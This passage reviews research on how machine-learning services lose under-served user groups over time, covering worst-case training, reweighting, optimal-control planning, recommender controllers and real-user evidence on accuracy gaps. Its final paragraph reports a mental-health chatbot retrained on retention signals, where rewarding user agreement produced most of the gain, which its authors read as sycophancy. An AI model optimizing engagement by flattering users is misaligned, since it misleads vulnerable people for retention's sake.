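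The threshold helps explain why the classifier stayed stable. With natural logarithms, the logistic loss is about 0.69 for a point on the dividing line, and it exceeds the 0.95 threshold only if the point is more than about 0.46 units on the wrong side. Correct classifications and narrow misses therefore have no effect on training. Once the classifier makes no clear mistakes on group A, tilting the line further in A's favour brings no benefit.

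Hashimoto and colleagues also varied the size of the smaller group, and accuracy for that group was still 75 percent when it made up 1 percent of the data. The guarantee doesn't explain this result, because even with the constant as printed, it covers only groups with a share of at least 3 percent. In their three-group median task, worst-case training made the equal split the only stable steady state.

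These simulations used clean data, simple models and the same retention equation as the theorem. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested worst-case training in an autocomplete study with real users.

### Steering towards a chosen mix of groups

A company that knows its users' groups can take a more direct approach. Saig and Rosenfeld consider a target mix of groups, s*, that is an unstable steady state under ideal retraining. When the actual shares are s, the company trains as if they were 2s* − s, the mirror image of s about s*.

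Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5) and group A has grown to 60 percent, so s = (0.6, 0.4). The company trains as if the shares were (0.4, 0.6). It can do this by weighting each group's examples by

$$w_k=\frac{2s_k^*-s_k}{s_k},$$

which gives 2/3 for A and 3/2 for B. The formula printed in the paper is upside down. It would give A a weight of 3/2 and B a weight of 2/3, so A would count as 77 percent of the data and the drift would speed up.

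Training on the mirror image reverses the usual drift away from the target, and Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the target becomes stable.

Mirror-image training differs most clearly from worst-case training in the mean-estimation example under imitation. Worst-case training sets θ to 0 and gives both groups the same risk, so the shares stay at 60 and 40 percent. Mirror-image training sets θ to −0.2. Group A's risk is then 1.44 and group B's is 0.64, so B regains its lost share.

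The proof applies only near the target. If the target were (0.3, 0.7), A would need a negative weight once its share passed 60 percent. Even if the target is an equal split, each B example counts as much as 361 A examples when A's share reaches 95 percent. The company also has to choose a target at which ordinary training already gives the groups equal accuracy, because all the weights equal 1 at the target and any difference in accuracy would push the population away from it again.

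This reweighting kept the even mix stable in the CIFAR-10 experiment, even though the networks were not ideal and so fell outside the theorem. However, Saig and Rosenfeld measured accuracy only at certain mixes and interpolated between them.

### When high losses come from bad data

Without group labels, worst-case training can't distinguish a neglected accent from faulty recordings, because both produce high losses. In the mean-estimation example, 80 percent of the data is in group A, at +1, and 20 percent is in group B, at −1. Suppose a fault changes some of A's data to +5, and these corrupted points make up 6 percent of the total.

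| Data | Training | θ | Risk of A, correct data only | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Average-loss | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Clean | Worst-case, radius 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6% corrupted | Average-loss | 0.84 | 0.03 | 3.39 |
| 6% corrupted | Worst-case, radius 16 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The corrupted points are just numerous enough for the ball to cover them as if they were a group. Worst-case training then places the model halfway between these points and B, which more than doubles B's risk compared with average-loss training. Hashimoto and colleagues recognize this problem and leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

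DORO, one of several methods researchers have since tried, discards a fixed fraction of the data before calculating the worst-case risk, choosing the examples whose removal makes that risk as low as possible. This could remove a small accent group along with the bad recordings. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, add that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to come close to the best solution.

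Their own algorithm works even if an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the training data, with an error that grows in proportion to √ε. But it uses a different kind of ball, which limits how far examples can move instead of how much their weights can change. For the linear models it covers, the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's parameters. The penalty doesn't depend on whose losses are high, so it gives no extra weight to a neglected group.

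Other methods look for patterns in the errors, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys several of them. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) gives more weight to regions of the input space where the model makes many errors. A later method, Sure, does so only where the error rate is statistically significant, and then also raises the weight of correctly classified examples in that region. Sure is therefore less likely to respond to random errors, but it can't guarantee fairness for any particular demographic group.

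### When the bound is too loose

Even with clean data, the worst-case risk can be far above any group's actual risk. Suppose group B makes up 20 percent of users and group A the rest. If the model gets 10 percent of A's requests and 20 percent of B's wrong, its overall error rate is 12 percent. The table shows the highest error rate that different kinds of reweighting can produce.

| Permitted reweighting | Worst-case error rate |
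|---|---|
| Chi-squared ball, radius 16 | 100% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 4 | 77% |
| Any weights up to 5 | 60% |
| Only the groups' shares can change | 20% |

With a radius of 16, a reweighting can put all its weight on errors, whichever group they come from. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct response a loss of 0, the worst-case risk depends only on the overall error rate, so minimizing it does not favor a model that is fairer to B. Worst-case training therefore needs a loss that also measures how wrong the output was, such as the logistic loss in the simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when losses vary little within each group, and loose when a well-served group has a few users with very high losses.

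Limiting each weight directly, as in the third row, gives a tighter bound and protects every subset that contains at least a fifth of the data. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) cites a 2023 method that controls the loss of all subpopulations above a given size and has guarantees for finite data.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, argue for allowing only changes in the groups' shares, as in the last row. In one of their examples, a model gives a positive prediction to 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. As the second group's share rises from zero to one, the overall rate falls in a straight line from 80 to 40 percent, so it stays within that range for every possible mix. To get this precision, the company needs group labels during training.

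A low worst-case risk also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. According to Wang and colleagues, some studies find that improving worst-case performance makes error rates more equal between groups, while others find that it doesn't. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss users it favours may not be the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

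### Models that fit every training example

Reweighting has little effect when the training losses are already near zero. A large neural network can often fit all its training data, including the examples from a small group, and still make more errors on that group's new requests than on other groups' requests.

The thesis *Contextures* (2025) examines this problem for models with more parameters than training examples. In a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent changes the parameters only by adding combinations of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, gradient descent from a given starting point can reach only one solution that fits every example. Weighting the examples differently changes the path to this solution but not the solution. The thesis extends the result to very wide neural networks, whose predictions become almost the same as under average-loss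 training.

An experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates the linear case. Training on average loss, training with fixed weights and repeatedly raising the weight of the worse-served digit all produced the same model. The models differed only when regularization, a penalty on large parameters, was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. In a large comparison cited in the thesis, reweighting was also no better than average-loss training on most real datasets.

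The theorem assumes that every example keeps a positive weight, so it doesn't strictly cover the chi-squared method, which gives zero weight to examples with losses below η. With a fixed threshold, training has nothing left to improve once every loss is below η, and the model may differ from one trained on average loss. But a large network could get every training loss below η and still misunderstand many of B's new requests. Stronger regularization or stopping training early can make the weights matter again, and new recordings from B can help even when putting more weight on the old ones doesn't.

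## Planning a sequence of models

Worst-case training picks each model using only the current round's data. A company that can anticipate users' reactions could also consider who will still use the service many rounds later. Chen and colleagues calculate a sequence of models in advance, using an approximate equation for how users react. Raab and colleagues measure the reactions with small experiments and adjust the model one step at a time.

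If every error is equally likely to drive a user away, average-loss training is the best plan for a single round, because it makes the fewest errors among active users and so loses the fewest of them. But it doesn't account for the fact that keeping a user from one group may increase later participation more than keeping a user from another.

### Densities as the state, models as the controls

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time, for example by deciding how hard to fire a rocket's engine at each moment of a flight. The *state* describes the system at a given time, and the *controls* are the quantities the planner can set. For Chen and colleagues, the state is the list of the groups' participation densities, and the controls are the model's parameters, θ_t, in each round t. The planner seeks the best possible score for the densities in the final round, T.

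The planner has to predict how each model would change the densities. Tracking every person would be too complicated, so Chen and colleagues use a simpler *surrogate*:

$$d_k(t+1)=\beta(\kappa_k)\,\bigl(1-d_k(t)\bigr)+\sigma(\kappa_k)\,d_k(t).$$

κ_k measures how badly the model serves group k, β is the fraction of absent members who join, and σ is the fraction of active members who stay. Both fractions fall as κ_k rises, and the planner can fit them to data.

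Chen and colleagues set κ_k to the worst-case risk within a chi-squared ball around the group's own data, with radius (1/d_k − 1)². The radius grows from 0.01 at a density of 0.9 to 2.25 at a density of 0.4. In effect, the surrogate treats a group's active members as those with the highest losses. Under the stay-or-return rule, however, active members tend to have lower losses, because people who get errors leave.

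Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same models, the surrogate predicts densities no higher than it would if κ_k were the group's ordinary risk. The proof compares two versions of the surrogate, so it doesn't show that real participation will be at least as high as the forecast.

### Working forward and then backward

The calculation uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that an optimal sequence of controls has to meet. Chen and colleagues search for such a sequence by repeating three steps:

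1. Start with any sequence of models and use the surrogate to simulate the densities up to round T.
2. Work backward from round T, calculating how much a little extra density in each group would add to the final score.
3. Adjust each round's model to get the most value from the next round's densities.

They combine the last two steps, adjusting the model for round t before moving back to round t − 1. If p_k(t) is the value of extra density in group k in round t, then

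$$p_k(t)=\sum_j p_j(t+1)\,\frac{\partial d_j(t+1)}{\partial d_k(t)},$$

and the new θ_t is the one that maximizes the sum of p_k(t+1) d_k(t+1) over the groups.

Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of prospective users and start with densities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model is a number θ from 0 (ideal for A) to 1 (ideal for B). The error rates are 0.4θ² for A and 0.4(1 − θ)² for B. Errors affect people at random, and q = 0.1 and r = 0.05 as before. To keep the arithmetic simple, this forecast uses ordinary error rates instead of the worst-case risk.

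Average-loss training sets θ to B's share of active users, which is 0.40 at first and 0.38 two rounds later. After three rounds, the densities are 0.56 for A and 0.34 for B. If the score is the sum of the logarithms of the final densities, the value of extra density for a group in round 3 is one divided by that group's density, which is 1.77 for A and 2.92 for B.

The value one round earlier depends on how much of the extra density would last. For B, about 86 percent would remain in the next round, so the value in round 2 is 2.92 × 0.86, or about 2.52. The best θ is B's weight after multiplying each group's density by its value in the next round.

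| Round | B's share of active users | Value of A's density next round | Value of B's density next round | New weight of B (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.30 | 2.18 | 53% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.52 | 2.52 | 52% |
| 2 | 38% | 1.77 | 2.92 | 51% |

With the new models, group B's density ends at 0.39 instead of 0.34, and group A's at 0.50 instead of 0.56. The total density falls slightly, but the logarithmic score improves. In this example, planning amounts to average-loss training with weights that depend on the future value of each group's participation as well as its current size.

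Chen and colleagues apply the same procedure to classifiers, using a numerical search in step 3. They also penalize changing a model's predictions too much in one update, because the surrogate is less reliable for models very different from those already tried.

### How well planning worked in simulation

Chen and colleagues compared their method with six alternatives. Three were average-loss training, worst-case training, and minimax training, which uses group labels to minimize the highest loss of any group. The other three used reinforcement learning, which improves a sequence of decisions by trial and error over many simulated runs.

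The artificial data consisted of two clusters of points, one for each group. The other tests used the Adult and COMPAS records, with 1,000 people of each gender. The majority always started with a density of 0.6 and the minority with 0.4. The table gives final densities under the rule that one error can make a user leave.

| Training method | Artificial data, minority | Adult, minority | COMPAS, minority | COMPAS, majority |
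|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | 0.920 | 0.318 | 0.274 | 0.790 |
| Best reinforcement learning method | 0.645 | 0.285 | 0.264 | 0.753 |
| Average-loss | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.271 | 0.793 |
| Worst-case | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Minimax | 0.224 | 0.252 | 0.256 | 0.785 |

Planning made a very large difference on the artificial data. It brought in most of the minority with little loss to the majority, which still ended at 0.97. The decision boundary only mildly favoured the minority.

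The advantage nearly disappeared on the other datasets. On Adult, optimal control beat average-loss training by less than 3 percentage points, and the minority still shrank. On COMPAS, the difference was 0.3 points. Planning may have helped less on these datasets because it can move errors between groups and rounds but can't remove errors that every available model makes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the similar results on COMPAS to a smaller difference in representation between the genders. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their setup, which used equal numbers of men and women and the same starting densities as in the other tasks. COMPAS is also an odd test of participation, because its records describe criminal defendants, who can't opt out of a risk assessment.

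Worst-case training had by far the smallest gap in participation between the groups on COMPAS, at 15 percentage points compared with 52 for optimal control. But it achieved this by losing users from both groups, with participation falling from 0.6 to 0.34 in the majority and from 0.4 to 0.18 in the minority. The resulting variance of participation is only about 0.006, which would satisfy Raab and colleagues' limit with a tolerance of 0.01.

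Worst-case and minimax training also did worse than average-loss training on the artificial data, even though worst-case training had prevented a collapse in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. The two simulations have different rules. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, individuals leave after their own errors, so the remaining users may have low losses even in a badly served group. A method that uses only active users' losses then has little to correct.

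When users left after three errors, optimal control again had the highest minority density on Adult, at 0.397 compared with 0.363 for average-loss training. The paper's text gives optimal control's density as 0.81, but the logarithmic score in its table matches 0.397. On COMPAS, optimal control and all three reinforcement learning methods reached 0.317, compared with 0.316 for average-loss training.

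### What the planning guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that an update never reduces the discounted sum of future participation in the true population if the planner chooses the models and the surrogate together to maximize the participation that the surrogate predicts, minus a penalty. The penalty is for the surrogate's errors and for large changes to the model.

The theorem requires the true population to be one of the candidate surrogates. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a surrogate that tracks only densities can't meet this requirement, because the effect of a model depends on which members are active. Suppose the model permanently misclassifies 20 percent of a group whose density is 0.5. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the next density is 0.525 if none of the misclassified people are active and 0.345 if all of them are, so it can't be calculated from the current density alone.

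The penalty is also hard to calculate because it includes the surrogate's error for the new model, which a company can observe only after deploying that model. The theorem assumes that the planner finds the exact optimum, but the algorithm searches step by step and may stop at a worse solution.

The printed proof also has a gap. The objective subtracts a fixed term that depends on the largest permitted change to the model, and the proof omits this term when it evaluates the old model. With the term included, the argument shows only that participation can't fall by more than an amount proportional to the permitted change. Even if fully proved, the theorem would rule out a decline in participation but wouldn't guarantee that any group's density tends to 1.

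A real company would also face practical obstacles. The method needs group labels, the number of prospective users, and data that represent absent members. In the experiments, the planner could test many sequences of models on the same simulated population, but a company can't return its users to their starting state to try another sequence. Pontryagin's principle yields a fixed plan for one starting point, so the company has to recalculate the plan if users react unexpectedly. Chen and colleagues note that this requires a lot of computation for large models, and suggest a linear surrogate that would be easier to solve.

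### Why ignoring reactions can make everything worse

Raab and colleagues avoid needing a complete forecast. They assume that each group's participation, d_k, responds immediately to its current loss, R_k, so that d_k = f_k(R_k). They also assume that a company can measure how a small change in the model would affect participation. The company minimizes the total loss, the sum of d_k R_k over the groups, while keeping the variance of participation within a tolerance ε.

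In the quarter-circle example, where the best possible loss is −1, suppose the company starts with losses of −0.75 for group 1 and −0.66 for group 2, and retrains on the assumption that its users will stay the same. It chooses the point on the circle with the lowest total loss for the current densities, and users then stay or leave in response.

| | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Density of group 1 | Density of group 2 | Total loss |
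|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.75 | −0.66 | 93% | 70% | −1.16 |
| After one retraining | −0.80 | −0.60 | 97% | 40% | −1.02 |
| After two | −0.93 | −0.38 | almost 100% | 1% | −0.93 |

The company expected a slight improvement each time. Instead, both the total loss and the gap in participation rose. A small change in group k's loss affects the total by

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial R_k}\sum_j d_jR_j=d_k+R_k f_k'(R_k).$$

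The first term is the effect on current users, and the second is the effect of people joining or leaving. At the starting point, the first term is 0.93 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 2, so favouring group 1 looks better. Adding the second term raises these to about 1.9 and 3.5, so favouring group 2 looks better. Group 2 is on the steep part of its participation curve, so serving it better would bring in many more people.

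Raab and colleagues also tested a method that accounts for users' reactions when minimizing the loss but not when measuring fairness. This method can get stuck at a worse solution. If group 1's loss is already −0.95, group 2 has almost no users left, and the company can lower the total loss from −0.95 to −1.00 by abandoning group 2 completely. Treating the groups equally would lower the total loss to −1.20, but the method can't reach that solution from −0.95 through small improvements.

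### Reducing disparity before loss

Raab and colleagues' own method, *constrained projected gradient*, adds a requirement to every update. Let H be the variance of participation minus the tolerance ε. The next set of losses has to satisfy

$$-\nabla H(t)\cdot\bigl(R(t+1)-R(t)\bigr)\ \ge\ \alpha H(t),$$

where the gradient ∇H includes people's reactions. The left side is the predicted reduction in variance. If the variance is above the limit, the company has to remove at least a fraction α of the excess, according to this prediction. Among the updates that do so, it chooses the one with the best predicted effect on the total loss, with a penalty for large changes.

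At the starting point in the table, the variance is 0.0138. If the limit ε is 0.01 and α is 0.5, the first update must remove at least half of the excess of 0.0038. If the predictions were exact, five updates would shrink the excess to about 3 percent of its original size. Once the variance is within the limit, the company can focus on reducing the loss, and the variance can rise again by up to a fraction α of the gap between it and the limit.

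Raab and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the method converges to a model that meets the limit and is locally optimal. No small permitted change to that model would lower the total loss, but a very different model might still be better.

The proof also assumes that the company can choose from the same convex set of group losses at every step, which is reasonable if it can assign people at random to different models. But if the set is fixed, having less data from a group never makes the model worse for that group. Another assumption is that active users are representative of their whole group, which is false if the people who get the most errors leave.

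There must also always be an update that makes the required progress. Such an update may not exist when a group has nearly disappeared, because its participation curve is so flat there that even large improvements seem to have little effect. In the quarter-circle example, if group 1's loss is −0.95, no available model meets the requirement unless α is below about 0.11.

### Learning reactions from experiments

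The company can estimate the gradients by giving randomly chosen people slightly different models and comparing how many take part (A/B testing). This requires much less knowledge than Zhang and colleagues' procedure, which needs the complete equation for how users react.

But the experiment must be larger when the group is small. In the quarter-circle example, suppose the company wants to detect the effect of improving group 2's loss by 0.01, with a difference of at least two standard errors. It needs about 1,000 prospective users in each half of the experiment when the group's density is 70 percent, and about 24,000 when the density is just under 1 percent.

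The experiment has to sample from *prospective* users, including people who have already left. An experiment on active users shows who leaves but not who would return, because someone who never opens the app can't notice that it has improved. In practice, a company would have to tell absent people about the new version and then wait to see if they return, whereas the theory assumes an immediate response.

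Experimenting on people can also be wrong in itself. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by a coip flip, whereas a slightly different film recommendation does little harm. Raab and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the estimates may temporarily increase both loss and disparity, and that unfairness may stay large for many steps before the method converges. For high-stakes uses, they suggest limiting cumulative unfairness instead.

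### The Census and film-rating experiments

Raab and colleagues tested their method on US Census records from Alabama and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For each task, they trained 100 classifiers with different group weights and allowed any random mixture of them. The participation curves were artificial, and each experiment ran for 30 steps.

- **Income, two groups.** The classifier predicted income, and the groups were the people in the two income categories. The new method reached the only solution. The method that ignored reactions in its fairness measure got stuck at an unfair point, and the one that ignored all reactions ended with the highest disparity.
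- **Income, three groups.** The groups were people with incomes below $60,000, between $60,000 and $120,000, and above $120,000. The new method converged, but disparity rose at some intermediate steps. Raab and colleagues attribute this to large early steps, which the guarantee doesn't cover.
- **Film preferences.** The classifier used people's age, occupation and gender to predict whether their preference for mystery over adventure films was stronger than the median. Only the new method achieved similar participation by men and women.

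The new method found a fair local optimum in every experiment, and the simpler methods rarely did. But Raab and colleagues chose the starting points, participation curves and tolerances to produce a variety of outcomes, so the results don't show how often the simpler methods would fail in practice. They also ran each experiment only once, without varying the settings to test robustness.

The two-group income task is also unusually difficult because the groups are the categories the classifier predicts. A model that predicts a high income for everyone is always right for one group and always wrong for the other. Speakers of two accents have much more in common, so a single speech recognizer can come closer to serving both.

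### Recommender systems as control systems

Recent research applies similar ideas to recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or job candidates that users see. A recommender has to decide within seconds, but users and creators may take months to leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* therefore suggests two controllers. A slow one sets long-term targets, such as how much exposure each group of creators should get, and a fast one adjusts individual rankings to meet them.

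The fast controller can be simple. If a group's exposure is behind schedule, its items get a bonus proportional to the shortfall. Suppose a group should receive 30 units of exposure over 100 steps. After 50 steps it should have 15, so if it has only 10, the bonus is five times a constant that the company chooses. This rule doesn't require a model of how people behave, and it lets the company catch up when the group's items are most relevant.

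Choosing the target does require such a model. In an example from the same article, three groups of 100, 100 and 10 users watch three creators. Creator 1 appeals to both large groups, creator 2 mainly to the small one, and creator 3 to almost nobody. Creators usually leave if they get less than about 10 percent of all exposure. Showing everyone their favourite gives creator 2 less than 5 percent, so creator 2 probably leaves. The small group's satisfaction then falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

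Giving creator 2 an exposure of 12 percent would lower immediate satisfaction by about 4 percent, because some users in the second large group would see a less suitable video. Guaranteeing 12 percent to every creator would lower satisfaction by about 16 percent, because the company would also have to promote creator 3. Guaranteeing exposure in proportion to the relevance of each creator's work would keep creator 2 while lowering satisfaction by close to 4 percent.

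*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) studies platforms where viewers and creators can both join and leave. More viewers attract more creators, and more creators give viewers better content. Suppose one type of content always has a quality of 0.6. Another starts at 0.5 but would approach 0.9 if the platform recommended it to everyone, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each round. A platform that always recommends the best current option would never choose the second type, even though its quality would exceed 0.6 after two rounds and its gains would outweigh the early losses by the end of the fourth.

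The *look-ahead* method evaluates each recommendation policy using the populations it would lead to instead of the current ones. Always choosing the policy that is best for the current populations is provably optimal if extra creators improve quality linearly and equally for every type of content, and if viewers and creators also respond linearly. Looking ahead can help when these conditions fail.

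In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 groups of creators, the look-ahead method achieved higher total satisfaction than choosing the best current option. A second simulation used 4.7 million interactions from KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos, and estimated people's reactions instead of assuming the platform knew them. The two methods ended with similar satisfaction in this simulation, and a mixture of them did best. As with Chen and colleagues' method, planning had a much clearer advantage on artificial data. Kiyohara and colleagues measure total satisfaction, which can rise even if one group of viewers shrinks.

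Planning is harder if the platform doesn't know a new user's preferences. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) studies a recommender that knows what each type of user likes but not which type a particular person is. Each recommendation provides information, but a bad one may make the person leave. The paper proves that the best infinite sequence of recommendations converges for a broad class of these problems. The resulting algorithm performs worse when there are many more items than user types.

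Some methods target retention without planning the whole future. On matching platforms, *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* ranks people by how much a match would raise the probability that both sides stay. For example, a first match might raise one person's probability of staying from 50 to 70 percent, while an eleventh match raises another's from 95 to 96, so the first person should get priority. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) uses a simpler rule on a job-matching platform, raising the ranking of anyone whose recent matches fall below a threshold. Both approaches direct attention to people who might otherwise leave, but neither specifically protects groups.

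A controller can also pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model recommendations that change users' opinions. With one user, one topic and a neutral starting opinion, the cost that the platform minimizes at each moment simplifies to

$$w_P x^2-w_E\,xu+w_X u^2,$$

where x is the user's opinion and u is the position of the recommended content. The weights penalize extreme opinions (w_P), reward engagement (w_E) and penalize strong recommendations (w_X).

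For a given opinion x, the recommendation u = w_E x/(2w_X) minimizes the platform's loss, which is then (w_P − w_E²/(4w_X))x². If w_E²/(4w_X) is greater than w_P, the platform does better as the opinion becomes more extreme. With w_X = 1, an engagement weight w_E of 2 requires the penalty on extreme opinions, w_P, to be above 1, and doubling w_E requires w_P to be above 4. Mariano and Frasca show that when the reward for engagement is too high, opinions can grow without limit, or there may be no optimal recommendation.

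Their main result gives a similar stability condition for many users and topics. It assumes that the platform can observe everyone's opinions and knows how people influence each other, and that this influence never changes. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) extends this work to controllers with a restricted structure, which makes the optimization problem nonconvex and therefore harder to solve.

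*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* identifies the shortage of validated models of user behaviour as a major obstacle to this approach. Engineers can usually test a rocket's equations before launch, but to validate a model of its users, a platform would need to follow the same people for months and know what they would have done if it had recommended something else.

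## Evidence from real users

The theorems and simulations so far make assumptions about how people react to bad service. Researchers have tested several parts of the feedback loop on real people and systems, though usually one part at a time. They have plenty of evidence that service quality differs between groups and some evidence that failures drive users away, but they know very little about how a group's departure affects the next model.

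### The autocomplete study

The best-known test with people comes from the 2018 paper that introduced the retention equation. Hashimoto and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, classified by the writers' estimated demographic group. They trained ten autocomplete systems to suggest the next word from the previous one, five with average-loss training and five with worst-case training. In each set, the five systems differed in the share of African-American English, which made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent of the 366,361 training tweets. Because the total was fixed, a dialect with a small share also had few examples, and the effects of these two disadvantages can't be separated in this study.

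Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects. They clicked letters on an on-screen keyboard and could accept suggestions from one of the systems. There were 50 workers for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 responses in all. The workers then rated their happiness with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues treated the fraction who said yes as the retention rate. They fitted curves to the answers to cover other mixes of dialects, and simulated later rounds with the retention equation.

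In the minority condition, median satisfaction was 3.7 under average-loss training and 4.0 under worst-case training, while retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. For Standard-American English, worst-case training slightly lowered both. The higher retention in the minority condition halves the departure rate, from 0.3 to 0.15, so under the retention equation the minority group would eventually have twice as many users.

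That doubling assumes the workers would have done what they said. None of them had a chance to come back, and answering yes committed them to nothing. If real retention were 20 percentage points lower under both methods, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.65, and the long-run user count would grow by only 43 percent. The samples were also small. With 50 responses, a measured rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, although fitting one curve to several mixes reduces this error.

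The workers copied tweets in a dialect the researchers assigned them, regardless of how they normally wrote. People who write in that dialect every day might react more strongly to bad suggestions, or might be used to them. The satisfaction score is also a rough measure, because workers rated their happiness with the whole task, including the clicking. The researchers used a separate question about the suggestions only to catch careless answers.

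Still, Hashimoto and colleagues chose the training mix and method themselves, so the study is experimental evidence that both affect what people think of a system. The workers' comments also suggest that training loss doesn't fully measure satisfaction, because people valued correct completions of slang more than those of common words, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Unequal quality

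Gaps in speech recognition accuracy between groups of speakers are well established, and newer systems haven't reliably closed them. Metzger and colleagues found a statistically significant decline in the accent gap between 2021 and 2025 on only two of their eight datasets, and on one of those, the newest system's gap was back to the average for the whole period. Progress was also less steady for minority accents. On one dataset, a 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier one from OpenAI for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda.

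The size of the gap depends on the company. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial recognizers on speakers from the Pacific Northwest.

| Word error rate | African American | White | Chicano | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
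| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's recognizer made fewer errors on its worst-served group than any other recognizer made on its best-served group. Someone who gives up on one recognizer may therefore be able to switch to a much better one, if they know about it and can use it on their device.

For chatbots, the best evidence comes from comparing languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using translations corrected by medical experts. On questions with fixed answers, average accuracy was 6 points lower in Thai than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu. The five proprietary models were 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in the languages with less digital text than in those with more. The gap was 10 points for one open model and 27 for another, though both had the same overall accuracy of about 65 percent.

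Some gaps between languages have narrowed, but others remain large. A 2024 study found more serious errors in Haitian Creole medical translations, but *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four leading models translated patient information into Haitian Creole as faithfully as into widely used languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports accuracies of 60 to 69 percent in the languages with the least data, on a test where guessing would give 50 percent, compared with almost 99 percent for the best models in the languages with the most data.

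Machine-translated tests can understate how much worse a model performs in other languages than in English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models averaged 91.2 percent on an English reasoning test and 81.2 percent on human translations of it, a gap of 10 points. On translations by a language model, they averaged 87.1 percent, a gap of about 4 points. A company that tests its chatbot this way may conclude that it serves everyone almost equally well.

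Evidence on dialects is weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) reports that most earlier evaluations used synthetic or stylized text, or text without its context. Its tests use 100 excerpts from real conversations.

### Do errors make people leave?

In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed usage logs from Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Only 10 percent of first-time users who hit an error came back, compared with 53 percent of those whose first visit succeeded.

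This comparison is observational. People who hit errors may have asked for something the tool couldn't do, and might not have returned anyway. These errors were also complete failures, which are more obvious than a misheard word or a subtly wrong answer.

Under Chen and colleagues' stay-or-return rule, everyone stays after a correct response, but only 53 percent of Asta's new users ever came back when the tool worked. That figure matters as much as the 10 percent return rate after an error. Suppose the errors caused the whole difference between the two rates, the same rates applied to every visit, and groups A and B had error rates of 10 and 20 percent. About 49 percent of A's users and 44 percent of B's would then stay each round. With equal arrivals, B would settle at 48 percent of all users, compared with 33 percent if errors were the only reason to leave. Quality has less effect on the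 mix of users when most people leave for other reasons.

In Liang and Wassink's survey of speakers of under-represented US dialects, 49.8 percent said they stop using speech recognition when it fails to recognize them. The figure ranged from 36 percent on the Gulf Coast to 80 percent in Tucson. But the survey covered only regular users, so many of those who stopped must have done so only temporarily or with only one product. It also had no comparison group of speakers for whom speech recognition works well.

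*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people were shown an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool on a task that paid $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 with one error, $0.24 with three and $0.21 with five.

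Errors reduced people's willingness to use the tool only slightly. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the same success rate would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Whether the errors occurred on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The experiment took place in a single session, so it measured what people would pay but not whether they would return.

Two field experiments measured return visits. In one of them, reported in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) retrained Ash, a mental health chatbot, using its users' recorded behaviour. The new version favoured replies that tended to precede good signs, such as users expressing appreciation, gaining an insight or coming back later. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each arm, this version raised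 the proportion who returned on day seven by 2.6 percentage points.

This covers one pass from user data to a new model and back to user behaviour. Better retention does not necessarily mean better service. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95 percent of the gain in predicted retention from the full set of signals. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

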